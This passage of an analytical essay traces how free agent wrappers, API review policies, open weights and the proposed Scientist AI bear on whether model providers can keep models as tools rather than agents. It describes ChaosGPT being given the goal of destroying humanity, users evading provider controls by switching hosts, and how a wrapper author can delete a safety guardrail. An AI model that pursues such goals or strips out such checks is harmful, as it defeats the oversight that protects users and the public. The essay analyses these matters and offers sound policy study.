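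An established company can therefore build an agent without a free library. Its engineers can write the loop themselves, and they spend their time connecting it to the company's systems and working out when to trust it. A lone developer without that time can get the loop from a free library, but won't have the experts who checked the outputs in most of these companies.

### Agentless and what came after it

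Fixed steps were once the better choice even for software repair, where agents now dominate. In *Agentless* (July 2024), Xia, Deng and colleagues asked whether the task needed agents at all. In their workflow, the model reads a list of the project's files and names those that might contain the bug, and a search based on similarity of meaning adds others. The model then sees only an outline of those files, picks the relevant functions, reads them in full and narrows the problem down to a few places to edit. It writes several candidate repairs, along with tests meant to reproduce the bug. Ordinary code runs these tests and the project's existing ones, ranks the repairs and submits the best.

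On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs, Agentless fixed 96, or 32%, at a cost of $0.70 per bug. No open-source agent scored higher at the time. OpenAI then used Agentless to show the coding ability of its GPT-4o and o1 models. The benchmark had flaws, which affected Agentless and its rivals alike. In 4.3% of the problems the description contained the exact fix, and in another 10% it lacked information needed to solve the problem.

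Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' difficulties on the models available at the time. Models misused complicated tools, struggled to choose among too many possible actions and rarely noticed that earlier information had misled them. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns, which made it very hard for a person to find where it went wrong. These are all reasons not to trust a 2024 model to choose the steps, and they would matter less with a better model.

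Models did get better, and by 2026 the plain loop of mini-SWE-agent was solving more than 80% of SWE-bench Verified. Fixed procedures were still in use in June 2025, when *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* found entries that weren't agents. It described both kinds of entry using the same phases, such as locating the bug, writing a repair and checking it. Agentless has those phases too, but an agent's loop can go back and look for the bug again when a repair fails.

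The case for simplicity has held up better than the case for fixed steps. Agentless was simpler than the agents it beat, but it needed separate prompts and code for each phase, while a newer agent loop gives the model a command line and lets it work out the phases. For a developer starting on code repair today, an agent is usually easier to write and performs better. This outcome follows from Branwen's argument, and Anthropic's advice to choose the simplest system that works now also favors an agent.

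Software repair suits agents unusually well because tests can show within seconds whether an attempt worked, and a bad repair does little harm if it hasn't been released. Most of the systems that Pan and colleagues studied get no such feedback. A mistake by an AI agent handling insurance may come to light only when a patient's approval is late or the company has lost money, long after the agent has stopped running.

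## Did free wrappers take the choice away from the maker of the model?

Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed could have let their software act alone but chose not to. Their caution doesn't help a model provider that wants its model to stay a tool, because the provider sells the same model to thousands of customers, and any one of them can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with free code and giving it a database password.

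### Ten reasons, posted in a hurry

Seth Herd wrote *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* in April 2023, when Auto-GPT and BabyAGI were new. Herd used "agentized" for language models run in loops like theirs. The post lists ten reasons for the claim in its title, and Herd admitted to being "suddenly unsure of everything in alignment".

Herd was struck by how little work the loops had taken. BabyAGI took about three days to make, and GPT-4 wrote its code. Herd expected the internet to be full of such bots within a year. Somebody had already created ChaosGPT by giving Auto-GPT the goal of destroying humanity. It was not capable enough to get far, but Herd noted that it would improve with every better model or wrapper. Since anyone could start such a system, Herd thought that defending against hostile ones would eventually require very strong global monitoring.

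Herd was writing about the world's safety more than about providers' choices, but the post supplies most of an argument about those choices:

1. A provider releases a model that only returns text.
2. Customers can call the model in a loop and run what it writes.
3. The code for the loop is free.
4. So the provider cannot keep the model a tool.

Jaan Tallinn had made nearly the same point in 2011, when he asked whether it wasn't rather trivial to add a main loop to an adviser. The first three statements were true by the end of 2022. The conclusion follows only if the provider also can't see what its customers are doing or can't stop them.

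Whether the provider can see the choice depends on the wrapper. The provider cannot tell from its traffic whether the shop program prints the model's SQL or runs it, because the request is the same either way. A loop is much easier to spot, because the wrapper has to send back the list of callable tools and the result of every step. A customer can change the labels, but the requests still have to include what the model can do and what has happened so far. The longer an agent works, the more of its activity passes through the provider's computers.

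### Five users and a demonstration video

In 2020 and 2021 OpenAI asked customers what they were building, so it did not have to work this out from their traffic. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a 2021 book on GPT-3, an application counted as live once it served the model's output to more than five people, colleagues included. A developer who exceeded that limit without approval could lose the API key without warning and possibly be banned permanently.

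OpenAI collected the details on a form, including who the users were, how long inputs and outputs could be, and which safeguards the developer had, such as humans in the loop. Applicants also sent a short video of the program at work, including its response to at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a question or a refusal. When it opened its code-writing model, Codex, to developers, anyone who wanted to add it to an approved GPT-3 application had to apply again.

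A script like Nat Friedman's natbot would have stayed under the five-person limit, because people ran it on their own machines with their own keys.

OpenAI had no general rule about automated action, but several of its specific rules dealt with it. According to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as social media posts. In February 2021 it clarified that generators of tweets and Instagram posts were not allowed. Its documentation also called a system safety-critical if it was connected to physical machinery that could cause harm, according to a reply in the forum thread *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*.

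OpenAI came closest to Karnofsky's distinction in a 2022 white paper on the European Union's AI Act. It said it would not support a customer using GPT-3 to determine who is eligible for a job, but might support one using GPT-3 to suggest text for job advertisements that a person reviews before publication. Job advertisements are also simpler and less risky than hiring decisions, so human review was not the only difference. Still, OpenAI was sorting its customers partly by whether somebody read the output before it took effect. It said it could do this because it offered GPT-3 through an API.

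OpenAI did enforce its rules. In 2021 Jason Rohrer ran Project December, a site where people could make their own GPT-3 chatbots, and one man made one that imitated his dead fiancée. Futurism reported that OpenAI told Rohrer to water the project down or close it. OpenAI could clearly shut down a customer's product. But the chatbot only talked, and few customers had built anything that took actions, so the case is weak evidence of how strict OpenAI would have been with agents.

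Other providers copied the approach. According to Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence*, AI21's usage guidelines were very similar to OpenAI's, and in many places AI21's terms of use mistakenly linked its own name to OpenAI's company charter. Google built one of its limits into its Cloud Vision API, which could recognize the faces of only a particular set of celebrities, and also restricted who could use the feature.

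These controls had drawbacks. One developer in the forum thread complained that new rules had disallowed an application halfway through its development. Shevlane accepts that such controls concentrate power in AI companies, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules instead. Shevlane also doubts that open release would spread power as widely as people assume, since each user can use the model freely but has no say in how others use it.

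### The day after LangChain's first commit

OpenAI relaxed its controls in stages. It dropped the waiting list for the API on 18 November 2021 but kept the review (OpenAI, 2021). The change log in its *Usage policies* (2025) records two further changes. From 25 October 2022, developers who followed the policies no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application. From 9 November they no longer had to register applications, and OpenAI relied on automated and manual monitoring instead.

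Harrison Chase made the first commit to LangChain on 24 October, one day before OpenAI ended registration, so OpenAI cannot have been reacting to the library. LangChain got its first agents about two weeks after registration ended. Wrappers therefore did not defeat OpenAI's review, which OpenAI had already removed.

OpenAI gave two reasons. Its *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs*, from March 2023, credits better automated monitoring, and Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* reports OpenAI's statement that it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications. Earlier experience probably mattered too. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it had not expected to be common, such as promoting dubious medical products or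 role-playing racist fantasies. A form that asks about anticipated risks is not much use against misuse like this. *Lessons learned* also reports that limiting the length of outputs had little effect on violations.

Monitoring is good at catching spam because spam is visible in the text. It is much worse at detecting whether a person approves each action, because approval happens in the customer's own software. With a form, OpenAI could ask customers directly. When it replaced the form with monitoring, it may well have become better at catching misuse, but it lost its most direct way of telling tools from agents.

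The rule that remained, in the October 2025 version of the policies, forbids automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as employment, credit, insurance, housing and medicine. A lender that let a model refuse loans by itself would break this rule, but the shop that let a model delete old customers would not. OpenAI can withdraw access from customers who violate its policies, but it first has to learn that nobody was reviewing the decisions.

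### Forced, or shown a market?

By June 2023 OpenAI had released plugins and function calling, which made it easier for its models to act. A provider determined to keep its model a tool would have released neither. So either free wrappers forced OpenAI to add these features, or OpenAI saw in the wrappers something it wanted to sell.

Free wrappers could have forced OpenAI to train its models to call functions only if it stood to lose something by refusing. The obvious loss was customers, who could have moved to a provider that did. That pressure comes from rival providers, and free wrappers add to it only by making it easy for customers to find out that they want an agent. OpenAI also charged by the token, which gave it its own reason to want agents. The evidence fits demand better than compulsion, although a company facing strong demand and strong rivals may see little difference between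 them.

In a comment from around the end of 2024, Herd was no longer sure that agentized models had changed the alignment landscape, and said progress had been slower than expected. Herd gave two main reasons. Models had been worse than expected at step-by-step reasoning until companies trained them specifically for it, as OpenAI did with o1. Agents had also been bad at reading web pages until they could use vision, as Anthropic's Claude did when it learned to operate a computer. In both cases the missing ability came from companies that train models. If providers had stopped at GPT-4, free loops such as Auto-GPT would have kept failing.

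But a provider that only wanted to sell advice would have wanted most of those improvements too, because better reasoning and the ability to read a chart or a web page also make a model a better adviser. Some training specifically helps a model act, such as practice at clicking buttons or recovering from errors over a long task. A provider could leave that training out and offer a worse agent, but leaving out the rest would also make the model a worse tool.

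### OpenClaw loses its flat rate

OpenClaw, one of the five wrappers in the *ShellBench* comparison, is a free personal agent. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a side project called Clawdbot. It remembers what its user has told it, calls tools, takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and works with models from several companies. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

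Many people ran OpenClaw on Claude through a flat monthly subscription. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its subscriptions would no longer cover such third-party programs. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) gives noon Pacific time on 5 April as the start of the change, while The Next Web gives 4 April. The earlier date is more likely, because The Next Web published its article that day and described the change as already in force.

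Anthropic's stated reason was capacity. Boris Cherny, who runs its coding agent Claude Code, said that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that Anthropic was giving priority to customers of its own products and API. An agent can send requests all night, without the pauses a person takes to read and think. The Next Web put the cost of a full day of heavy OpenClaw use at $1,000 to $5,000 in API prices, compared with $200 a month for a top subscription.

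Those daily figures must describe extreme cases. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst reports that using the program every day for coding, reviewing documents and reorganizing files cost $25 to $50 a day once Anthropic charged for it separately. That is $750 to $1,500 in a 30-day month, roughly four to seven times the $200 plan. An increase that steep effectively prices out hobbyists.

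Anthropic still allowed people to use OpenClaw. Users could buy extra usage on top of their subscription, at a discount of up to 30% if they paid in advance, or use an API key and pay by the token. Subscribers got a one-time credit worth a month's fee. The Decoder reported that Cherny also contributed improvements that made OpenClaw cheaper to run. Claude Code, itself an agent that edits files and runs commands, remained covered by the subscription, which suggests that Anthropic was not trying to stop its model from acting as an agent.

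Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, saw a competitive motive. He accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features into its own closed product and then locking out the open one. He and an investor, Dave Morin, had asked Anthropic to reconsider and won a one-week delay. The timing fits his account, but the capacity problem was also real, and no public evidence settles how much each mattered. Both explanations concern who pays and whose agent people use, not whether software should act.

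Anthropic billed these programs separately, so it could recognize them, at least when they used a subscriber's login. It could probably have refused them too. It also had a good deal of leverage, because it probably handled most of OpenClaw's traffic.

That leverage covered only Claude. The Forrester analyst kept OpenClaw and redirected its requests to Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The bill fell by a factor of about 20. The analyst still used Claude for serious coding, but the personal assistant didn't need it. A provider therefore has most of what it needs to keep its own model from acting for a customer, but the customer can still get an agent unless other providers make the same decision.

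### The missing code in DialoGPT

All of these controls depend on the model running on the provider's computers. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and the company cannot see the requests, cut anybody off or change the rules later.

Shevlane explains this by pointing out that a model is both a tool and a file. An API lets people use the tool without getting the file. Publishing the weights gives them both, and they can pass the file on to others. In 2019 Microsoft researchers tried a compromise with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often wrote offensive things. They published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. People could find substitutes for that code online. Shevlane uses the case to show that withholding information is a poor way to separate good uses from bad ones. The case also resembles the argument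 about wrappers, because outsiders could supply the code around the model that Microsoft had withheld.

Researchers have looked for ways to restrict what people can do with a published model. One method distills it into a smaller model with a simpler structure, which is harder to retrain. Another, called MimosaNet, adds weights that make the model's performance collapse if anyone changes it. Both protect against the removal of a safety feature by further training. An agent loop doesn't change the weights, so even a model that nobody could retrain would still run in one. A third method encrypts the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. This limits who can run the model, but a customer with a valid key can run it in an agent loop without the maker knowing.

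For a few years, the size of the models helped restrict who could run them. An interviewee identified as Connor, from EleutherAI, a group trying to reproduce GPT-3 openly, told Shevlane that the hardware to run such a model cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Users complained that they couldn't run even a model about a hundredth of the size. Another interviewee thought the cost of computing gave OpenAI a lead of "a year, at best". A third, who evidently worked at OpenAI, worried that an open model would undercut the constraints OpenAI was trying to impose, including "requiring humans to be in the loop".

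That worry has largely come true, though it took longer than a year. People can now rent open-weight models by the token from companies that host them, much as they rent closed ones. Some of these models, such as Kimi K3, make capable coding agents. A hosting company has the same controls that OpenAI had in 2020, but a customer it turns away can go to another host or buy hardware to run the model.

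Shevlane argues that providers can keep control without a monopoly if the few companies able to build models of a given strength adopt similar rules. If one company publishes a comparable model, all of them lose that control, including those that published nothing. The company that trained an open model still chooses what to teach the next version and whether to release it, but it no longer controls how people use the current one.

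### An AI that only estimates

Some researchers want to settle the choice between tool and agent earlier, in the design of the model. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, goals, and the means to affect the world, and try to build a system with plenty of intelligence but as little as possible of the other two. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to work on Scientist AI.

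The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. In simplified form, it weighs the answer under each theory by how plausible the data make that theory, and adds up the results:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum runs over the theories. Today's chatbots learn by imitating people and then by earning approval for their answers. Bengio and colleagues think this training is a likely source of deception and unwanted goals. A Scientist AI would aim only to be right and to report its uncertainty when the theories disagree.

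Tallinn's objection applies at least as well to this system as to Karnofsky's tool. A programmer could list the possible actions, ask the system for the probability that each one achieves some goal, carry out the one with the highest probability, and repeat. This loop might work better than one built around a chatbot, because a planner needs reliable forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues themselves propose connecting the Scientist AI to agents as a guardrail, so their case does not depend on the system being impossible to wrap. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and the surrounding code would block the action if the estimate was above a threshold. Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned about a system that pursues goals of its own and deceives the people in charge of it. A wrapped Scientist AI would pursue the goal that somebody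 typed into the wrapper. If the design worked, it would still answer honestly when that person asked what else the chosen action would do.

This is a good reply to the fear that an adviser will secretly turn into an agent, provided that the design can be built and that training doesn't produce hidden goals anyway. It does little to stop a person from turning the adviser into an agent on purpose. Somebody who wants to do harm gets honest forecasts too, and whoever writes the wrapper can delete the guardrail, since it is only a check in the wrapper. A provider could instead run the check on its own computers and decline to answer when a customer's questions looked like steps in a harmful plan. That would work only while the model stayed behind an API, so the maker would have to keep the weights private even if the model was designed not to act.
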